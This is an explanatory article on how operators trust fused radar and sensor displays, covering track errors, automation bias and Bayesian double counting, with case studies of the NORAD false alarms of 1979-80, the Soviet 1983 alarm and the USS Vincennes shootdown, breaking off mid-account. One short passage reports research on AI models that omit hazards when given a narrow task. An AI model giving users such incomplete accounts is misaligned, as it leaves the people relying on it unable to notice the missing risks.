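# Operator trust in fused sensor displays when the tracks may be false or fabricated

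## How a track reaches the screen, and what it means to trust it

Air defence crews, ship watch teams, pilots, air traffic controllers and military analysts usually work from a fused picture rather than raw sensor output. This display merges reports from several sensors or units into one view and draws a symbol for each aircraft or ship. Some merging is unavoidable because no single radar covers a whole region without gaps, and nobody could compare a dozen radar screens by eye while a missile is on its way. But merging puts several layers of calculation between the sensors and the operator. Some symbols carry the wrong identity, some are out of date, and a few correspond to no real object. Dismissing a correct symbol can get people killed, and so can believing a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

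Each symbol on the display represents a track, the running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity that software builds from repeated sensor reports. How much an operator should trust a track depends on what went into it, but much of that information is lost before the symbol reaches the screen.

### From echo to symbol

A warship's radar sends out a pulse and receives an echo from an airliner 150 kilometres away. The echo's delay gives the range and its direction gives the bearing. Rain, waves and electronic noise also produce signals, so the receiver registers a detection only when the signal exceeds a threshold. In *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, an engineer's account of how naval radars share data, Bath (2002) calls these detections "anonymous" because, to a first approximation, they look alike whatever produced them.

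By this point, an echo that barely crossed the threshold counts the same as one that cleared it by a wide margin. The screen also shows the airliner as a point, which hides the shape of the error. A modern radar can measure range to about 20 feet, Bath notes, but no antenna that fits on a ship or aircraft can measure angle anywhere near as finely, so the region where the airliner may be is thin along the line of sight and wide across it.

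Tracking software then works in a loop. Association groups the detections that seem to come from the same object, filtering calculates position and velocity from the group, and prediction carries the estimate forward to the next sweep, where it helps to settle which new detection belongs. Stripped down, the filtering step is:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

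Designers choose the gain. A small gain smooths out noise but makes the track lag when the aircraft turns, while a large gain makes the track follow turns promptly but jitter in level flight. When a symbol moves straight ahead, an operator cannot tell from the symbol whether the aircraft is flying straight or the filter has yet to catch up with a turn.

Because the detections are anonymous, the software associates them with tracks largely by position. When two aircraft fly close together, their tracks can swap, so that track 1 follows the aircraft that track 2 used to follow. If someone had already marked track 1 friendly and track 2 hostile, the labels stay with the tracks, and a missile fired at track 2 flies towards the friendly aircraft. Designers can make the matching rule stricter, but then they get dual tracks, two symbols for one aircraft. Bath rates these as less serious than swaps,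 but says one harm is that they undermine operators' confidence in the whole picture, since operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there. With either rule, the screen doesn't show the groupings that the software considered and rejected.

Each track has a number that the system and its operators use to refer to it. This number identifies a series of calculations, which may or may not have followed one aircraft throughout, though crews naturally speak of the number as if it were the aircraft. The number alone does not record swaps, merges or reassignments.

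Up to this point nobody knows what the aircraft is, and identity comes mostly from radio. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civil transponders answer air traffic control radars similarly, and many aircraft also broadcast a position calculated by their own navigation equipment. EUROCONTROL (2025), the European air traffic management organisation, lists edition 1.21 of June 2025 as its specification for track messages, and *Asterix category 062* (2025) sets out the fields. The military IFF modes 4 and 5 have four possible entries, none of which is "enemy": no query sent, friendly, unknown, and no reply. "No reply" could mean an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. When a symbol turns hostile, a person or a rule has inferred this from the aircraft's speed, course, origin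 and lack of reply, but the symbol's colour shows the operator only the conclusion, not the reasoning.

The same format can carry detailed provenance, the record of which sensors and processing steps produced a displayed item, and when. It holds the age of the last report from each type of sensor, in steps of a quarter of a second for most of them. Single-bit flags mark a track as simulated, tentative, "coasting" (no fresh update within a set time), or based on a flight plan because no surveillance data was available. The field for the altitude's source includes the entry "default height". Another flag marks a potentially false track, including one whose self-reported position failed a check for spoofing. According to the specification, whether and how the controller's screen shows that flag is "a local matter", so a workstation can receive the warning without showing it to the controller.

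Next the warship shares its track with other units over a data link. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* lists radar, sonar, IFF, electronic warfare, self-reporting and visual observation as sources of the information such links carry, and these give very different grounds for believing a track. Bath describes an arrangement called reporting responsibility, used on Link 16, the standard NATO data link, and on its predecessor Link 11, in which the units agree on which of them has the best track of an object and only that unit transmits. Describing a track and its errors in full takes 33 numbers, but this scheme sends position, velocity and one coarse index of accuracy, and the receiving crew never gets the measurements.

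Delay adds to the loss. If a radar measures every 2 seconds but the network passes on an update only every 12, a receiving unit may have to extrapolate for 14 seconds, in which an airliner covers about 3.5 kilometres. Bath calculates that the longer wait makes the region of uncertainty three to five times wider, but the symbol on the screen stays the same size.

AI now adds labels, rankings and summaries on top of this. An image detector outputs a bounding box, a class label such as "truck" and a confidence score, as *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes for self-driving cars. Some systems combine raw sensor data before detecting anything (early fusion), and others merge the detections from each sensor (late fusion). In both, each stage relies on the previous one being correct. A confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the label is right nine times in ten, especially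 in conditions unlike the training images. A ranked list does not show the operator the reasons for the order or the items below the cutoff.

An operator reading a written summary cannot see what it leaves out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a specific task, omit hazards they would otherwise report, and argues that a user who trusts the model is poorly placed to notice. The summarising model also uses other systems' output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests, in software security, whether a language model relies too heavily on another program's assurances. If a summarising model does this, it passes errors from those systems on to the operator in fluent prose.

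### Four ways a track can be untrue

A false track is any displayed track with no real object behind it, whatever the cause. One can appear when noise crosses the detection threshold on several consecutive sweeps, or when an overly strict matching rule splits one aircraft into two tracks. Pointing a sensor of a different type at the same spot will often show that a track is false. But a real aircraft at the edge of radar coverage also produces a tentative track from a single sensor, so these signs justify only a check.

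A misidentified track represents a real object but gives it the wrong identity. Causes include swaps, bad matches between tracks from two units, garbled codes and hasty inferences from silence. Another radar is little help and may mislead the operator, because it confirms only that something is flying there at that speed and height. A radio call or a visual sighting can help establish what the object is.

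Simulated and outdated tracks can look flawless, because exercise software is designed to imitate real traffic and an old track was accurate when a sensor last updated it. Operators can identify these tracks by the simulation flag or the age of the last report in the track's record. An operator who can see neither has little evidence of a problem until the symbol behaves in a physically odd way or someone looks out of the window and sees no aircraft there.

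Unlike the other causes of bad tracks, fabrication is deliberate. A fabricated track may have no object behind it, or it may give a real object a false position or identity. An adversary can introduce it when a crew already expects an attack and shape it to match what they expect. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2026) uses "false tracks" for accidental ones and "spoofed tracks" for planted ones. In the sensor networks it studies, a receiving unit cannot verify that the sender observed the track at all. Khan and colleagues point out that an attacker may also target the fusion logic itself. Operators can look for disagreement between sources that should agree. For example, the European format has a flag for broadcast positions that conflict with other surveillance data.

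### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will be right, and reliance is acting on what the system shows. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on both, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether operators rely on a system. A watch officer who doubts the display may still act on it if no other information will be available in the next forty seconds.

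Calibration is the match between how much operators trust a system and how often it is right in the situation at hand. Lee and See divide poor calibration into overtrust, which leads to misuse, and distrust, which leads to disuse. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

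Trust has to be judged in the situation at hand because a feed's reliability can change. Suppose a feed is right 99 times in 100 over a year, but only 60 times in 100 while someone is jamming it. An operator who always trusts it at 99% is well calibrated over the year but trusts it far too much during jamming. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for trust that follows such changes, and "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes one part of a system from another. Functional specificity would let an operator accept a symbol's position while doubting its identity. A fused picture makes this difficult because it draws both with the same crispness.

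They also trace trust to three kinds of knowledge: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Crews usually know most about its past performance. That record is decent evidence about faults, which recur at a steady rate, but much weaker evidence about fabrication, because an adversary may not interfere with the system until a critical moment.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple simulated cockpit and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions.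 The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Yet they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below the true figure of 94%. This is the clearest reason to treat trust and reliance separately, because a crew's professed scepticism is poor evidence of what it will do. The aid still improved performance overall, since students with it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly and students without it about 84. The participants were undergraduates working in a cubicle, so their error rates should not be applied to a ship's watch team.

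The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Omission errors are harder to measure. A common measure, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is how often people abandon a correct first judgement because of wrong machine output. This captures only commission errors, and it requires a judgement formed without the machine, which operators rarely have when the fused picture is their only view of the airspace.

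### How much a second report should count

Saying that someone gives a report too much weight implies that there is a right weight. Bayes's rule supplies it. In odds form:

odds after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the threat is real, divided by the probability of getting it if the contact is harmless.

Suppose that one contact of a certain kind is hostile for every 100 that are harmless, so the prior odds of a threat are 1 to 100. Two feeds both mark a contact hostile, and each is 20 times as likely to mark a hostile contact this way as a harmless one. If the feeds make their errors independently, the odds become 1/100 × 20 × 20, or 4 to 1 in favour of a threat, a probability of 80%. Now suppose that the second feed copies its identification from the first over a data link. It repeats the first feed's mark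 whether or not the contact is hostile, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds are then 1/100 × 20, or 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. The operator sees two feeds in agreement in both cases, and can tell the cases apart only by knowing where each feed got its identification.

Full repetition is the extreme case, but Bath mentions a subtler one, in which a sensor can lower its detection threshold for an object that another sensor is already tracking. This helps keep track of faint targets, but it also makes agreement between the sensors easier to obtain and therefore weaker evidence that the target is real.

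Fusion software can make the same mistake when it calculates position. If two tracks each have a typical error of 100 metres and the errors are independent, averaging them reduces the error to about 71 metres. If both rest on the same measurements, the average still has a typical error of 100 metres, but software that assumes independence reports 71. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) traces this false precision to counting the common information twice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that streams can overlap because they share a map or a prior estimate, or because one already incorporates the other. A method called covariance intersection can combine estimates without knowing how much their errors overlap, though it gives up some precision. In a simulated test in *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026),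 fusion that assumed independence became more overconfident as the overlap increased, while covariance intersection remained conservative.

People have no such remedy built in. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw partly on the same evidence. Earlier experiments found this habit, called correlation neglect, in other settings. In the model, advice helps only when its new information outweighs the damage from double counting. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and with high overlap, the assisted human is never the best choice. The result is mathematical, with medical diagnosis as the running example, and its thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. But it shows that an informative report can leave a person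 worse off than no report, purely because they misjudge where it came from.

The possibility of fabrication also makes a report weaker evidence of a threat. Suppose a report appears for 95% of real threats and for 0.1% of harmless cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, and prior odds of 1 to 100 become 9.5 to 1 in favour of a threat. If there is also a 5% chance, in harmless cases, that an adversary has fabricated the report, it appears in about 5.1% of harmless cases (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), and the likelihood ratio falls to about 19. The same prior odds then become roughly 5 to 1 against a threat.

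The sensor has not changed in this example, and improving it would hardly help. Even if it produced no false alarms of its own, the ratio would be only 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Somebody has to estimate the 5% from what is known about who is nearby, what they can do and what they would gain, because it is not a sensor statistic. A second feed would not raise the ratio above 19 if the same deception fools both feeds, so raising it takes a source that the adversary cannot reach.

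## False missile attacks on American warning displays, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, although satellites and radars had detected nothing. Seven months later a hardware fault put missiles on the screens again. Both times the duty officers concluded within minutes that the attack was false, mainly because they could compare the display with data directly from the sensors.

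The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, ran the warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and radars then looked for the missile. NORAD's computers analysed the results and sent them to the Pentagon's command centre, an alternate command centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

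Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of conference call in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held a missile display conference over any odd reading. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started protective steps, such as readying airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

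### Test data on the live screens

In November 1979, NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified records, calls this a distortion. It says NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

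Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced, and NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars detected none and the satellites showed no launches. The radars, the satellites and the satellites' data links were all working normally.

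According to Brown, the officers took less than six minutes to determine that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data ran for three minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had better access to information, but he also had a department to defend, and his memorandum did not satisfy the White House. The Office of the Historian's *National Security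 Policy* reproduces a note in which the deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called the memorandum an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could tell from it what had happened. Carter wrote on his own copy that Brown should have told him immediately.

The display was convincing partly because it showed a textbook attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at all four command posts, which made a local glitch seem unlikely, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out. But the simulated data had entered upstream of all four screens, so three of the feeds count as copies of the first in the earlier arithmetic, and their agreement added almost no evidence of a real attack.

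### Stray 2s in a test message

The June 1980 fault was further downstream, in a communications computer. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other posts to show that their lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip in the computer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

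That computer only packaged NORAD's finished analysis for transmission, and NORAD's own screen received the analysis by another route. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that the false numbers therefore never appeared on NORAD's screen. NORAD also had no way to see what it was sending out. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate centre's showed 9,000. The numbers appeared so briefly that nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD opened a technical investigation.

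The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The two accounts together give this sequence:

| Minutes after the first false display | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC, after a brief all-clear: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | SAC had told crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard |
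| 12 onwards | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference. NORAD reported no attack. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

Officers at the Pentagon could tell that the report of 220 impacts was false because they were still there. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The duty officer nevertheless raised the conference a level, which the senators explain as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference of that kind also set off military action. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the conference was under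 way, even though operators no longer trusted the display and, by the senators' account, NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's 2,020. A program installed after 3 June to catch a recurrence failed to stop the error. SAC's crews started their engines again, three days after the same fault had put false missiles on SAC's screen. The other posts called a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, but SAC did not end its alert until the seventeenth minute. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting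 Office, lists a threat assessment conference that day. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the incident stayed below that level, and Brown's account agrees.

The diagnosis doesn't clearly explain how stray 2s would produce a count of 9,000, and Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect 46-cent chip fail again in tests. However, Hart and Goldwater list an engineering analysis that blamed the chip.

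Sources disagree on the date of one famous story about these alarms. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly learned by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number fit June better, since SAC's screen had shown 200 missiles and then 2,020. However, the story also includes a mistaken exercise tape, which belongs to the November alarm.

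### Why asking the sensors worked

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers doubted the attack in June: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts. Only the lack of detections would have helped officers much in November, because the false attack followed a realistic pattern and appeared at every post.

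The lack of warnings from the sensors mattered because the satellites and the main coastal radars for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. Neither the test data nor the faulty chip could affect these direct lines. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore had two separate calculations of a submarine-launched attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Brown told Carter that both appeared on the same boards, so in June the officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

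SAC had no direct line from the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles, which reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 of these missiles, its officers could check the satellites themselves but had to ask NORAD about the radars, which they could do by telephone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director in the mid-1980s normally contacted sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch appeared. Someone at a radar site can report what the radar is detecting without relying on the screen in doubt.

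A lack of detections is evidence against an attack only if the sensors are working, so it matters that Brown also recorded the state of the satellites and radars. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the November alarm would have been much more serious if communications had been down. In a real attack, early missiles might also destroy sensors, and officers would then have to work out whether a silent radar had detected nothing or had been destroyed.

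Direct checks also fail when the sensor is wrong. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October, five weeks before the test data appeared. A radar on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Calling that radar would have produced the same report. The Pentagon's duty officer did not issue a wider alert because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body falling out of orbit.

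Sensors can also correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in an exercise, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the officers knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. If that exercise had coincided with the false numbers of June, the satellites would have confirmed that missiles were in the air.

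### Keeping tests away from live warning

After November 1979 Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data still passed as real twice the following March. On 5 March the computer at a radar site not yet in service associated a simulated target with a real one. On 6 March a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. This time NORAD had notified the participants 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights and opened a voice line, so they recognised the problem at once. No forces moved on either day.

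NORAD then set up a $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs that duplicated the functions of the live system, so programmers no longer had to test software on the computers that monitored for missiles. Crews still need to practise with simulated objects, but they can do so in simulators with no connection to the live display. The Air Force also created a unit to keep exercise data apart from real data. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says that the unit sets up about 150 tests and exercises a year, keeps all the participants on a voice call, and has had no such accident since 1980. This is the Air Force's own account, and Carter's note contradicts its claim that the command posts notified the president in 1979.

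In response to the June fault, NORAD gave the filler message a format with no space for missile numbers. It also added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever one reported an attack. The command posts kept voice circuits permanently open. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring and that the computers at NORAD and at other commands did not process data identically.

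### Time, expectation and the Soviet alarm of 1983

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for six or eight minutes of checking. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner. On 3 October, when Odom picked up the telephone and wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", that much checking would have taken too long. SAC's old rule saved time by having crews start their engines before anyone had checked the warning. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because it was reversible and many more decisions had to be made before a nuclear attack. GAO later took a harsher view, telling Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

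The officers also had good reason to expect a false alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had assessed all of them with "no" confidence. The reasons Hart and Goldwater recorded do not include the implausibility of a surprise attack, though somebody probably thought of it. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officials might have been jumpier if relations with Moscow had been in crisis.

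Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false attack appears on the display one day in 100, somewhat more often than the two or three computer and communications faults a year that NORAD estimated, and that a real attack always appears. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so if the odds of an attack on a quiet day are 1 to 100,000, a display showing one raises them only to 1 to 1,000. In a crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 100, the same display makes an attack as likely as not. Suppose also that working sensors would all miss a mass raid one time in 1,000. If none of them detects one, the crisis odds fall back to 1 to 1,000. On a quiet day an officer could dismiss the display because an attack was already so unlikely, but in a crisis almost all of the reassurance would have to come from the sensors.

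The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was a harder test of how expectation affects an operator's judgment. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes an American review's conclusion that Soviet leaders feared the United States might be preparing a first strike. When a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were approaching, the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

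Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. These reasons are sensible, but a recollection he repeated many times is weaker evidence of his thinking that night than the 1979 and 1980 memoranda are of the American checks. The World credits him with stopping a retaliatory launch. That claim is even less well supported, because his job was to report the warning, and others decided whether to fire.

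The Soviet error also began in the satellite system, so a direct line to the satellites would have carried the same false warning. Only a different kind of sensor could have shown that the warning was false, and radars could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon. Petrov said that until then he had to rely on the small size of the attack as evidence of a false alarm. The same reasoning would have misled an officer in November 1979, because the simulation showed the massive strike that everyone expected at the start of a real war.

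An adversary could also exploit such habits of doubt. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who handled random errors well could have coped with a real attack that began with "stray and erroneous data" fed into the system. After the third false alarm in ten days, Brown told Carter he was determined that the experience should not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm.

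## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. But the ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off, and its computers recorded an aircraft climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civil transponder code. The errors arose between the operators' consoles and the captain, unlike in 1979 and 1980, when false missiles appeared on the warning screens.

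The fullest record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains findings by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and endorsements by General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which logged the radar tracks and most of the operators' button presses. But the tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior assistants. The internal voice circuit was not recorded either, so the investigators had to rely on the crew's memory of what they had told one another.

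### Seven minutes from runway to impact

During the Iran-Iraq War, American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. At 06:43 UTC that morning, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written for the Navy's historical command, recounts that both ships had entered Iranian waters against standing orders after a gunboat fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:47, Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. It was 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai passed almost directly over the ships.

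The tapes and testimony give this sequence, with distances from the Vincennes in nautical miles:

| Time (UTC) | Recorded distance and altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Radio operators began warning the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14. A forward gun jammed |
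| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | The frigate USS Sides gave the last warning on the civil distress frequency. Reports of a descent reached Rogers |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The crew sent a last warning on the military distress frequency. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet |

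The aircraft got its hostile label before there was any evidence about it. The task force's instructions told ships to mark every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" ("unidentified assumed hostile" in Crowe's endorsement). Because the rule covered airliners and fighters alike, the label did not show which had taken off, but it did shift the burden of proof. Crowe wrote that as long as the contact might be hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would an F-14. Crist said he would have the instruction corrected.

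Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox counts seven and three. The pilot answered none of them. The task force's briefing had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. On the civil frequency, the ship's crew addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course, speed and altitude. Fogarty thought these calls were ambiguous because a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the crew meant. He also thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and two sets of air traffic controllers. The ship's crew could not quickly call the controllers because each American ship had only one suitable radio, and retuning it could take an hour.

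Meanwhile the gun battle took up most of the captain's attention. The ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew worked at their consoles. Fogarty estimated that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between when Rogers first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat and when he decided to fire.

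### How the airliner became an F-14

The IFF system of the time used several kinds of query, called modes. Military aircraft answered in mode II, while both military aircraft and airliners answered in mode III. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could answer in mode II. When the identification supervisor saw a mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, it looked like strong evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

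The reply probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, which set his IFF equipment to accept replies from around the airfield. This query area did not follow the symbol, and he would have had to move it by hand. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner came seven miles closer in roughly its first two minutes of flight, so his equipment was still accepting replies from an area the airliner had left.

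A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas would normally have been too far away for its reply to reach the ship. But that day a layer of air near the sea surface was bending radio waves along the water, an effect called ducting, so signals travelled much further than usual. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached a reply from the airfield to the airliner's track. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent it, and Crist called the explanation plausible but unproven.

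The ship had better evidence. Its main computer automatically queried each track once a minute and matched the replies to the track's current position. For Flight 655, it recorded only the civil code, 6760 in mode III. After the F-14 report, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only mode III, and the mode II reply never recurred.

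The crew had reason not to treat the civil code as conclusive. Americans had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in every mode and follow civil air routes, so an F-14 could also have sent a mode III reply. But the missing mode II replies were evidence against an F-14, because a fighter that had replied in mode II a minute earlier would probably have done so again unless its pilot had switched that mode off.

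An example with invented odds shows how much depended on where the IFF reply came from. Airlines had scheduled ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas that day, and F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day, so the odds that a departing aircraft was an F-14 were about 1 to 10. Suppose the gun battle raised those odds to even. If the reply certainly came from the departing aircraft, and an F-14 was 100 times as likely to send it as an airliner, the odds become 100 to 1. If the reply came from something parked at the airfield, it was about equally likely whichever aircraft had taken off, so the odds stay even. The supervisor's readout showed him the code but not where it came from.

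Within a minute the identification was circulating separately from that single reading. At least ten people remembered hearing "F-14" over the internal circuit or in the room, and an operator typed it beside the track on the large screen. Several people believed that the ship's signals intelligence team had reported F-14s, but the team member on watch denied this. Anyone who believed there had been such a report would have thought that two sources had identified the aircraft, when there may have been only one misplaced reply.

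The officer who then asked the task force commander for permission to fire described the target as an F-14, and the commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no working data link and could not check the identification, so his agreement added no evidence about what the aircraft was. Radio operators began to address their warnings on the military frequency to an "Iranian fighter" and then to an "Iranian F-14". If the airliner's pilot had somehow heard those calls, he would have had good reason to think they were meant for another aircraft.

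One officer objected when he saw the altitude rising through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and his air-warfare adviser that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The supervisor had checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared but had not found the flight. Cox blames the poor light, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure for the miss.

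### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers had told the task force that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar or other emissions from the supposed fighter. In the next minute the tactical information coordinator began calling out the aircraft's range whenever the circuit was free. Soon he was also reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. Fogarty's team placed the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when the tapes show the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet.

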